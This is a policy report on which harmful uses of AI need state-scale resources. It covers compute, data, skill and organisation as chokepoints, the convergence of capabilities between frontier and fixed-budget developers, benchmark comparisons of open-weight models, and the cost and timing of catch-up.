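# Which AI capabilities need state-scale resources and which do not

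## Background: scarce inputs, kinds of actor and kinds of control

Nonproliferation is the effort to keep a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors. Governments developed its methods for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and several now apply some of them to artificial intelligence. For AI, the first step is to sort harmful uses by the resources they need. Some need state-scale resources, meaning money, people, equipment and organisation that only a government or one of the largest companies can assemble. Others are, or soon will be, within reach of a small actor, such as an individual, a small group or a modestly funded organisation.

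Sorting capabilities by the resources they need matters because a control stops an actor only if the actor lacks something it needs and someone else can withhold it. A ban on exporting advanced chips can slow a government that wants to train a very large model, but it does nothing about a fraudster who needs only a laptop and a model that is already on the internet. Analysts use the word chokepoint for a scarce input or step that an actor cannot avoid and that a control can target. A government that treats a widely available capability as scarce burdens legitimate users and stops nobody. It can also make the opposite mistake, giving up a control that would have worked because it failed to see that a capability still depends on a rare input.

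### The nuclear precedent

In the early 1960s American officials expected nuclear weapons to spread widely, and President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Intelligence analysts had spent years asking which country would be the fourth to get the bomb. After France tested one in 1960, they began to refer to the "Nth country" instead. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a California weapons laboratory now called Lawrence Livermore, set up a secret exercise to find out how hard it would be for such a country to build a bomb. The question was whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could succeed with unclassified technology alone (quoted in National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Nth Country Experiment*, 2019).

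According to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute at George Washington University, the laboratory gave the task to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They worked from open literature and used the laboratory's computers for calculations. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because the managers feared that a facial expression might give something away. By April 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a complete design. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the Hiroshima bomb.

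Nobody built it, so that verdict rests on the laboratory's own experts. When an official asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not, because the laboratory hired selectively and these three were in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. Even so, a team this small had worked out from library books what the United States had tried to keep secret.

According to a cost estimate in the same records, the imaginary country's main expense was producing plutonium, one of the fissile materials that sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A typical plant would cost $60 million in the money of the day, plus some $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. The main obstacle was therefore producing the material, which required an industry, since three people could manage the design.

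That imbalance persists. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study by the scientific bodies that advise the US government, concludes that non-state actors cannot build and run the facilities that make fissile material, and that acquiring the material is the hardest step towards a crude device. It considers a lack of expertise a less certain barrier to a determined group. Governments have therefore focused on the material, and by 2018, 32 countries and Taiwan had removed all their highly enriched uranium. Guarding and shrinking stocks works against terrorists because they cannot make the material themselves, whereas trying to withdraw the physics literature would have achieved very little.

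Scarcity only partly explains why so few states have nuclear weapons. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts nine nuclear-armed states, well short of Kennedy's 15 or 20. Yet the National Academies found weapons-usable material in 22 countries. Some of those holdings are small, but the gap between nine and 22 suggests that treaties and political choice also held the number down. SIPRI describes the whole non-proliferation regime as weakening, and in May 2026 the members of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their third review conference in a row without an agreed final document.

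### How an AI model comes into being, and who can use it

Identifying AI's counterpart to fissile material requires a few terms. An AI model is a program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. To train a model, a developer feeds it enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The weights hold what the model has learned, so for most purposes, whoever has a copy of them has the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

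The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading AI system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first and most compute-intensive stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Running a model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the model. The gap has narrowed somewhat because developers now get much of their improvement by letting models work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering. A model may therefore need powerful hardware to run at its best.

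Who can run an AI model depends on how the developer shares it. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can watch for abuse, refuse requests, close accounts and repair faults for everyone at once. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code. Intermediate arrangements include letting customers adapt a hosted model without giving them the weights.

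A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself publishes open weights. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers whose capable models anyone in the world can download.

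The biggest difference between AI and the nuclear case is that model weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied. The cost of training keeps a capability scarce only until someone who has paid it publishes the weights or has them stolen.

An actor who can download a model may not be able to use it. Tse and colleagues note that serving and adapting the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and conclude that the risk from these models is concentrated among well-resourced actors.

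### Four resources, and the organisation that joins them

A harmful use of AI can draw on four kinds of resource, and deciding whether it needs state-scale resources mostly means finding out which of the four is scarce for the actor.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, which in practice means chips and the buildings and electricity they need. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why it attracts regulators more than data or algorithms do. Compute is detectable because large data centres are hard to hide, excludable because a seller can refuse a buyer, and quantifiable because an inspector can count chips. Its supply chain is also highly concentrated, so a few governments and firms can act on all of it. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that advanced chips resemble enriched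 uranium in being finite physical inputs, but think the differences between the two technologies outweigh the similarities.

Data means both the examples a model learns from and the records it works on once in use. Much training text is on the public internet, where no one can withhold it. Governments and large platforms hold other data, such as phone location histories, tax files and military sensor recordings, and can refuse to share it. They keep that control only while the data is secure, because data is as easy to copy as model weights.

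Hardware integration means joining AI to sensors, vehicles, weapons and communications so that they work together in the field. A model that can identify a truck in a photograph is only one part of a system that can find a truck in bad weather with its radio link jammed. The other parts are physical, and someone has to buy, assemble, test and maintain them.

Tacit skill is know-how that people gain by practice rather than from written instructions. In his briefings on the Nth Country Experiment, Frank said that many people after 1945 believed the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper, but he thought most technical people would consider understanding much harder to transfer. Tacit skill also matters in biology, where much depends on laboratory technique.

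Organisation turns these four into a working operation. It includes recruiting and paying people, buying supplies, keeping secrets and holding to a plan for years. The several hundred salaries in the plutonium estimate are a measure of how much organisation that project would need. A group with chips, data and a good engineer may still fail because nobody can coordinate them.

AI lowers some of these barriers more than others. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 essay by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, lists what a model can contribute: information, code, plans, translation, troubleshooting and speed. A model cannot contribute materials, facilities or legal authority. It may explain uranium enrichment, for example, but it cannot provide the centrifuges. So AI tends to weaken the knowledge barrier first, and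 controls come to depend more on the barriers that remain. Musheno therefore advises evaluators to measure how far a particular actor remains from causing a particular harm, and governments to protect the remaining barriers.

### The ladder of actors

Musheno pictures a harmful outcome as a gate whose height represents how difficult the outcome is to achieve, not how severe it would be. Actors start at different heights because a state or a trained expert already has much of what the task requires. The same model can therefore make a negligible difference to a novice and a decisive one to a well-equipped laboratory. Five starting levels are enough for most purposes, and the entries below describe the usual case.

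| Actor | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Personal skills, a computer, hosted models, small open-weight models | Staff, a laboratory, large amounts of compute |
| Small group | Several people's skills, some rented compute, basic equipment | Industrial facilities, restricted data, steady funding |
| Company or criminal organisation | A payroll, specialists, servers, suppliers | Legal authority over a territory, classified data, military equipment |
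| Small state | Armed forces, police, public records, budgets that last for years | A chip industry, a developer of frontier models |
| Major state | All four resources, and the organisation to combine them | In some cases, the newest chips |

The division between small and major states is worth keeping because the Nth Country Experiment concerned a small state. Under its rules, the goal was a weapon that would "give a small nation a significant effect on their foreign relations".

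Actors' money and compute do not always follow the order of the table. The largest technology companies have more compute than most governments, and Klyman and Piliero report that firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments produced two. These largest companies belong beside the major states for capabilities that depend on compute alone, but not for those that need an army or a census.

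Digital goods can also pass from more capable actors to less capable ones in a way that equipment cannot. Tse and colleagues divide the users of open-weight models into four tiers, from ordinary users to actors with resources comparable to a developer's own, and they stress the exchange between tiers. An ordinary user does not need the skill to remove a model's safeguards if a professional team has already done it and published the altered version. The user still needs the same hardware, though, and the largest models require a considerable amount.

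### Five families of control

The available policies fall into five families, which differ in what they withhold and from whom.

- Supply controls withhold a physical input, such as fissile material, advanced chips or the machines that make those chips.
- Access controls limit who can use a model or obtain its weights, for example by keeping the model on the developer's servers and checking the identity of customers.
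- Screening at a physical step places a check at the point where a plan has to become a material object, as when a company that makes DNA to order looks for dangerous sequences before it fills the order.
- Agreements between states commit governments to limits on what they possess or how they behave, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they restricted dangerous manoeuvres by their navies at sea.
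- Defence and preparation reduce the harm that an attacker can do, through measures such as software repairs, offline backups, early detection of outbreaks and stockpiles of vaccines.

Defence and preparation are the only kind of control that still helps once an actor has everything it needs. They are also hard to assess in advance. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against harms that involve AI.

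An analyst can match a capability to the right family of controls with five checks. The first is to state the harm, the actor and the level of performance the harm requires, because "AI-enabled attack" is too vague to test. The second is to estimate how much compute that performance needs and how fast that amount is falling. The third is whether it needs data that only governments or large platforms hold. The fourth is whether it needs hands-on skill, for which biological weapons are the main case, and the fifth is what hardware and organisation it needs, where most of the evidence comes from military systems. Cyber attacks combine easy and hard steps, so each part of the operation has to be checked separately. Identifying the scarce input leaves far fewer controls to choose from. The evidence comes from published model evaluations, export-control records and biosecurity studies. The checks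 require knowledge of what a harm would demand, but not instructions for causing it.

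## Define the harm, the actor and the level of capability needed

Field names such as "cyber" and "bio" are too broad to show what resources an actor would need. "Cyber" covers both a teenager defacing a shop's website, which takes a laptop, and an intelligence service hiding in a power company's network for two years, which takes a salaried staff. The first check is therefore to specify the outcome and the actor, then work out how capable a model must be for that actor to succeed where they would otherwise fail.

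### Ladders and gates

In the CSIS essay, Musheno defines a gate as the threshold beyond which one specified harmful outcome becomes feasible for one specified actor. The actor reaches the gate by climbing a ladder, whose rungs are the things the outcome requires, such as expertise, money, materials, staff, legal authority or a distribution network. A model may supply some of the rungs the actor lacks, and those still missing are the remaining distance to harm.

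On this view, an impressive skill is dangerous only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. It is significantly dangerous when it lets more people reach the outcome or makes the outcome much faster, larger, more reliable or easier to conceal. For example, a model can write propaganda in any quantity, but political influence also takes an audience, so a newcomer with no followers gains little. The actor also matters in Musheno's nuclear example. He cites a 2025 paper by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argue that AI may lower knowledge barriers for states that already have scientific staff, industry or civilian reactors.

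Musheno wants evaluators to state six things:

- the harmful outcome and its threshold
- the actor, with the ladder it already has
- the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
- the human and physical obstacles that remain
- whether the same capability also strengthens the defence

An official worried about "AI-enabled fraud" might define the harm as a thousand customers of one bank sending money to false accounts within a month, and the actor as three people with laptops who do not speak the customers' language. A model lets them communicate in that language and hold hundreds of conversations at once. They still need bank accounts to receive the money, and the bank can use a similar model to spot the messages. The model is easy to get and the accounts are harder, so checks on new accounts will probably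 stop more of this fraud than restrictions on the model.

Evaluators often don't specify the actor. In a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) reviewed how AI developers assess misuse and found that their assumptions about the attacker were often implicit or inconsistent. Explicit descriptions can also be vague. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, but a program fitting that description could have fifty scientists or five thousand.

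Zhang proposes describing an actor by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Evaluators would fix these before testing, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. Time is easy to overlook, but a group that can work for three years can absorb failures that would end a three-month plot. The profile should describe the actor before it gets the model. AI changes technical skill and knowledge most, so an evaluator who includes the model's help in the starting point will measure no effect.

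### A fixed level or a lead

After defining the outcome and the actor, the analyst has to ask whether the harm requires a fixed level of performance or a lead over others. A threshold capability enables harm once the actor's model reaches a fixed quality, however much better other people's models are. A lead-dependent capability is useful only while the actor is ahead of rivals or defenders. For example, a chess program on a cheap phone can now beat a world champion, so anyone who wants only to do that needs nothing stronger. But anyone who wants to win a tournament between chess programs needs a better program than the other entrants have, and will need a better one again next year.

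The distinction determines how long a capability stays scarce. A research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has worked out the mathematics by comparing two AI developers, one that spends the same amount on training every year and one at the frontier that spends more each year. Better chips and algorithms increase the effective compute of both, meaning their computing power adjusted for those improvements.

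In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) estimate that hardware improves by a factor of about 1.36 a year and algorithms by about 2.8. The effective compute of a developer with a fixed budget therefore grows about 3.8-fold a year. A frontier developer also triples its spending each year, so its effective compute grows about 11.4-fold. If they start level, the frontier developer has about 59,000 times as much effective compute after ten years.

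Whether that enormous difference matters depends on the measure of performance. Write P(C) for the performance of a model whose developer has effective compute C, and assume only that P is smooth and never falls as C rises. From a common starting amount C₀, the fixed-budget developer has aᵗC₀ after t years and the frontier developer has bᵗC₀, where a is about 3.8 and b about 11.4. The gap in performance is

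P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

and what matters is whether it shrinks to zero as t grows.

The performance gap between the two developers always closes on a bounded measure, meaning one with a ceiling, such as an exam score that cannot exceed 100%. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so both performances climb towards the lowest ceiling that performance never passes, and the difference between them shrinks towards zero. The proof does not depend on what the exam tests or on how much faster the frontier developer's budget grows.

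An unbounded measure has no ceiling, and there the outcome depends on how fast performance rises with compute:

- If performance rises in step with the logarithm of compute, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount, the gap is t × log(b/a). It widens every year.
- If performance rises in step with log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm, the gap settles at log(log b / log a). That is about 0.6 with these growth rates and natural logarithms, and it never closes.
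- If performance rises more slowly still, so that P(C) divided by log log C tends to zero, the gap closes even though there is no ceiling. The theorem adds a technical condition that rules out measures whose growth keeps speeding up and slowing down.

The boundary is very low. Raising compute a million-fold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ operations, increases log log C only from 3.83 to 4.09. Almost any unbounded measure used in practice grows faster than that. Fogelson and colleagues find that playing strength in games and the length of task a model can complete both rise roughly as a power of compute, so the frontier developer keeps its advantage on those measures.

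Rewards that depend on rank fall outside the theorem, because they depend on several competitors' compute at once. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, the leader wins the whole contract, however small its margin. Two models can therefore converge on the underlying measure while the frontier developer keeps winning every time. If luck also affects each contest, a developer with a tiny advantage wins only slightly more than half of them, so a tiny lead is worth little.

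### The same improvement on two measures

A single improvement can look large on an unbounded measure and trivial on a bounded one. Suppose a task consists of n steps, that a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and that one mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Turned round, the length of task that a model finishes with probability q is

n = log q / log(1 − ε)

| Error per step | Longest task finished half the time | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 69-step task |
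|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 steps | 95.1% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 138 steps | 97.5% | 71% |
| 0.25% | 277 steps | 98.8% | 84% |

Each row halves the error of the row above. The length of task the model can complete doubles each time, but its success rate on five-step tasks rises by only 2.4 percentage points and then 1.3, which may look as if progress has nearly stopped. Both measures are correct, and which one to use depends on the harm. If the actor needs help with a five-step task, the weaker model is already good enough, but if the operation has 138 steps and a failure has serious consequences, the difference between the two models is large.

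Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, under the standard relationship between compute and error. At the growth rates above, the frontier developer reaches that in a little under two years and the fixed-budget developer in a little over three. The model of independent steps leaves out that an AI system can often notice a mistake and go back to fix it, which makes long tasks less difficult than they appear in the table.

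### Which harms need only a fixed level

Fogelson and colleagues give examples of dangerous capabilities for which most of the harm may be possible once a model reaches a fixed level, such as automating a phishing campaign or guiding a novice through key steps of weapon-relevant work. Once the user can do the task, a better model adds little. Fogelson and colleagues also expect some quantities relevant to misuse to have no upper limit or to depend on how an actor ranks against others. These include the number of targets an attacker can reach, the speed of an attack and the ability to adapt to active defenders. Sorting four harms this way shows that a harm's field is a poor guide to which group it belongs in.

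| Label | Harm and actor | What success depends on | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A small criminal group breaks into firms that have left a known flaw unrepaired | The skill that the flaw demands | Threshold |
| Cyber | An intelligence service stays in a ministry's network while a security team hunts for it | An advantage over the team and its tools | Lead-dependent |
| Bio | A novice gets past a step of laboratory work that had stopped them | Advice good enough for that step | Threshold, though materials and technique remain |
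| Influence | A company keeps fake accounts alive on a platform that is removing them | An advantage over the platform's detection | Lead-dependent |

Both cyber rows could draw on the same model and the same skill at finding flaws, but they differ in whether anybody responds. A capability can also move from one kind to the other. Attackers lose a lead-dependent advantage when defenders catch up, but if a firm never installs patches, they face a fixed hurdle that increasingly cheaper models can clear.

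Threshold capabilities are the harder case for nonproliferation, because even a modest developer's effective compute keeps growing and eventually passes any fixed level that the frontier has passed. With Fogelson's growth rates, a developer with a fixed budget progresses at about 55% of the frontier's pace, so it takes 3.6 years to reach what the frontier reached in two, and about nine years to reach what the frontier reached in five. Export controls on chips also lengthen this wait. The wait applies to an actor that trains its own model. Anyone who can download a suitable one avoids it, which is why measured lags are far shorter.

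The theorem describes the long run, and the gap on a bounded measure usually widens before it narrows. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, the paper that began this line of work, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) studied a model's error in predicting text, which falls towards a floor. Under their main estimates, the gap is widest about three years after two developers start level. Under an older estimate of how error falls with compute, it is widest after about ten years. They call the period when large developers are far ahead a "governance window", because rules then need to cover only a few organisations, and warn that it also lets small groups accumulate power.

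Fogelson and colleagues plotted a stylised version using results from METR, a research non-profit that measures how long software tasks can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to half. On their curves, the frontier's advantage on one-hour tasks is widest around autumn 2026, at about 34 percentage points, and falls below five points only around 2032. The frontier's lead in task length keeps growing throughout. They assumed that the task length doubles every seven months, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noted in May 2026 that METR's results since late 2024 imply a doubling every 4.2 months, which would make the gap on one-hour tasks close sooner.

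The argument depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that all developers share in algorithmic progress. If leading companies keep their best methods secret, a developer with a fixed budget catches up more slowly, though it still does so eventually on a bounded measure as long as some progress leaks out. The second is that the relationship between compute and performance stays stable. Gundlach and colleagues doubted that their result would hold for models that learn from their own practice instead of from human text, and their data were mixed. Models at a fixed price had rapidly caught up with the best on one benchmark, while models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, had not clearly done so.

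The mathematics also cannot determine whether attack or defence gains when a capability spreads. One model may make it easier to find software flaws and another to fix them, and the result depends on how the two interact. Fogelson and colleagues leave that open, so an analyst who finds that a capability will reach small actors still needs separate evidence on the balance of harm.

### Reading the spread of a capability off one benchmark

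The most common mistake at this stage is to conclude that a dangerous capability has spread because an open-weight model nearly matches the frontier on one test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a clear example in May 2026. On tests that the Chinese company DeepSeek had chosen to report, its open-weight model V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. The model was about eight months behind on CAISI's own tests, which were fixed in advance and included unpublished ones.

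The individual scores show why. DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition. On a private test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46% and 79%. Both models were close to the maximum score on the mathematics test, so it could not distinguish the strongest model from a strong one, as with the five-step task above. An analyst would have judged the two models equal from the mathematics scores alone, but might have concluded from the puzzle scores alone that the capability was rare enough to be safe.

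Task length matters within a single field too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by four months on short cyber tasks and by nearly seven months on a simulated 32-step attack. AISI treats the simulated attack result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

Developers are now arguing over a similar shortcut for AI as a whole. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He wants the measure to inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity leaves out the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.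 According to his figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predict text almost equally well but score 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower, 137 against 149.

Gundlach and colleagues derived convergence in prediction error, which is closely tied to perplexity. Developers can therefore reach similar perplexity while their models still differ widely in capability. In November 2026, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* used 19 open-weight models to estimate how much improvement perplexity misses. At constant perplexity, the models' scores on a general capability index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models.

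Even a well-chosen test measures only part of the path to harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of when withholding a model's weights helps, distinguishes between the lag between model releases, the time an actor needs to switch to the new model, and an actual attack. A benchmark provides evidence only about the release lag.

The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how a single test can support two opposite conclusions. The institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, well behind the best American models, which averaged 28.5. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the most capable models.

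One success in ten may be enough for an actor who wants to get into some small, badly protected firm and can keep trying, and the gap to the frontier hardly matters in that case. The gap matters a great deal if a security team reacts to the first failed attempt. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test is good evidence about attacks on small, badly protected firms but provides very little evidence about attacks on defended ones.

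## Measure the compute needed and how fast that need falls

Once the harm, the actor and the necessary level of performance are clear, the second check is how much compute that level takes and how quickly that amount is falling. "The cost of AI" may refer to training a frontier model, adapting an existing model, running one copy, or running very many copies. These costs differ by factors of millions, so a group that could never afford to train a frontier model may easily afford the others.

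### Four bills

Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it lists, Grok 4's, took about 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In Epoch's cost estimates up to July 2026, which Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023.

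That figure covers only the final run, which produces the finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never released. Compute budgets have since grown. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

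Training at the frontier is therefore the clearest example of a capability that needs state-scale resources. A small state might find $500 million for one run, but it would also have to pay for the experiments needed to learn how to make the run succeed, hire some of the few people who can do this work, and spend more the next year because the frontier would have advanced.

Training a model some distance behind the frontier costs far less than training one at the frontier. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.AI, spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute over twelve months, according to figures Denain and Wu took from their share prospectuses. A well-funded company or a small state could afford that, but a criminal group almost certainly could not.

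Adapting an existing model costs less again. The formula that Denain and Wu use for final runs also gives a rough price for this:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed of a chip × share of that speed in use × 3,600) × hourly rent of a chip

These cost estimates are for a chip with a peak of 9.89×10¹⁴ operations a second, of which training uses 15% to 35%, rented at $1.50 to $3 an hour. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, a token being a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. For a firm adapting a model with 30 billion parameters to its own field, training on 100 million tokens (several hundred long books) takes 1.8×10¹⁹ operations and costs about $20 to $100. A model with a trillion parameters would cost about $700 to $3,400, and it would need many chips working together and somebody who knows how to run them. Failed attempts and preparing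 the text cost extra. On the same assumptions, renting chips for a run the size of Grok 4's would cost between $600 million and $2.8 billion.

Running one copy of a frontier model takes only a few chips, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*. He puts the weights of the leading open models at about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Holding them in chip memory takes at least thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes each, or about $20 to $40 an hour at the rents above. Most users instead pay a hosting company per token. When AISI let models work on a simulated network attack for up to 100 million tokens, an attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' list prices.

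The cost of running many copies grows in proportion to their number. A thousand jobs of 100 million tokens each would cost $1,190 with the cheaper model and $85,000 with the more expensive one, and a million jobs would cost $1.2 million or $85 million. An actor that wants its own capacity at the largest scale has to build it, and Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. The owners of those chips will be able to do things that nobody with a single copy can do, such as reading every message a country sends.

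| Bill | Recent figure | Who can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | Hundreds of millions of dollars for the final run, billions a year with the experiments | The largest companies, major states |
| Train a model some way behind | $141 million to $216 million a year in research compute | Well-funded companies, small states |
| Adapt an existing model | $20 to $3,400 in rented chips for 100 million tokens of text | An individual or a small group |
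| Run one copy | $1.19 to $85 for 100 million tokens | Almost anyone |
| Run a million such jobs | $1.2 million to $85 million | A company or criminal organisation with the cheaper model, a state with the dearer one |

### Falling costs help newcomers and leaders at once

Most of these figures date from 2024 to 2026, and the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance keeps falling. Heim and Pilz discuss how this affects different actors in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of a paper they wrote with Nicholas Brown. Training a program to sort photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over that period, the computing that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing the task needed every nine months. Together those rates would cut the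 price 160-fold over four years, close to the actual 200-fold fall.

Heim and Pilz separate two results of this trend. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment each year, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders also advance. In their illustration, a large developer reaches dangerous capability X first. By the time a smaller company can train a model with X, the large developer has reached a more dangerous capability, Y. A government can prepare for X in the interval before the smaller company reaches it, and the large developer could use its stronger model to build defences against X.

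Both effects occur even if the leader never shares its model. The leader loses its advantage on tasks with a performance ceiling, where the convergence theorem applies. If it publishes the weights, others gain the capability too.

The price of using a model at a given level of performance has fallen even faster than the cost of training. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. The price falls about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and about 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from the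 Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year on a similar measure.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall in prices. Its quality-adjusted index of 3,208 models sold by 86 providers shows prices roughly halving each year. It also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models reason at greater length and the extra tokens offset the lower price per token. The index is fragile, because removing tests that models may have seen in training changed the annual rate of decline by two-thirds.

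Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that is good enough, which is the one a small actor with a fixed goal would choose, while Zhu tracks the whole market, where many buyers move to better models that produce more text. The cost of a short, repetitive task will probably fall at closer to the faster of the two rates. For long jobs with many steps, the money an actor needs may hardly change from year to year, although the same money will pay for harder jobs.

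### How long a smaller actor waits

The access effect makes it possible to estimate how long an actor must wait before it can train a model to a level that the frontier has already reached. Suppose a leader reaches the level with compute C, and better algorithms divide the amount needed by g every year. After t years the level takes C/gᵗ. An actor with a thousandth of the leader's compute can reach it when C/gᵗ = C/1000, so

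t = ln(1000) / ln(g)

A thousandth of Grok 4's training run is 5×10²³ operations. By the formula above, that would cost $600,000 to $2.8 million in rented chips, a plausible budget for a small company. Barnett collects published estimates of g that run from 3 to 60, and how long the compute needed takes to fall a thousandfold depends heavily on which estimate is right.

| Actor's compute, as a share of the leader's | Wait if g = 3 | Wait if g = 20 | Wait if g = 60 |
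|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 2.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| A hundredth | 4.2 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| A thousandth | 6.3 years | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |
| A millionth | 12.6 years | 4.6 years | 3.4 years |

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Every actor gets the new algorithms at once, and no leading company keeps them secret.
- The actor's compute stays constant. Cheaper hardware shortens the wait, and the 1.36-fold annual improvement that Fogelson and colleagues estimate reduces 6.3 years to 4.9. An actor that raises its budget waits less still.
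- The actor has the training data and the staff to use the algorithms well.
- The actor wants a threshold capability, not a lead-dependent one.
- The actor trains its own model from the beginning.

Most of the uncertainty is in g. The lower estimates agree closely, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three of them. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4. *The Price of Progress* estimated about 3 from the fall in the price of open models, after dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware.

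The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, where Barnett also works, is a Californian organisation that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. Its researcher Scher estimated how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, which he distinguishes from progress at the frontier. Averaging the same data differently gave 16 instead of 60. He expected a figure of about 20 for the coming year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. Across that range, an actor with a thousandth of the compute would wait between 16 months and ten years to match an existing capability.

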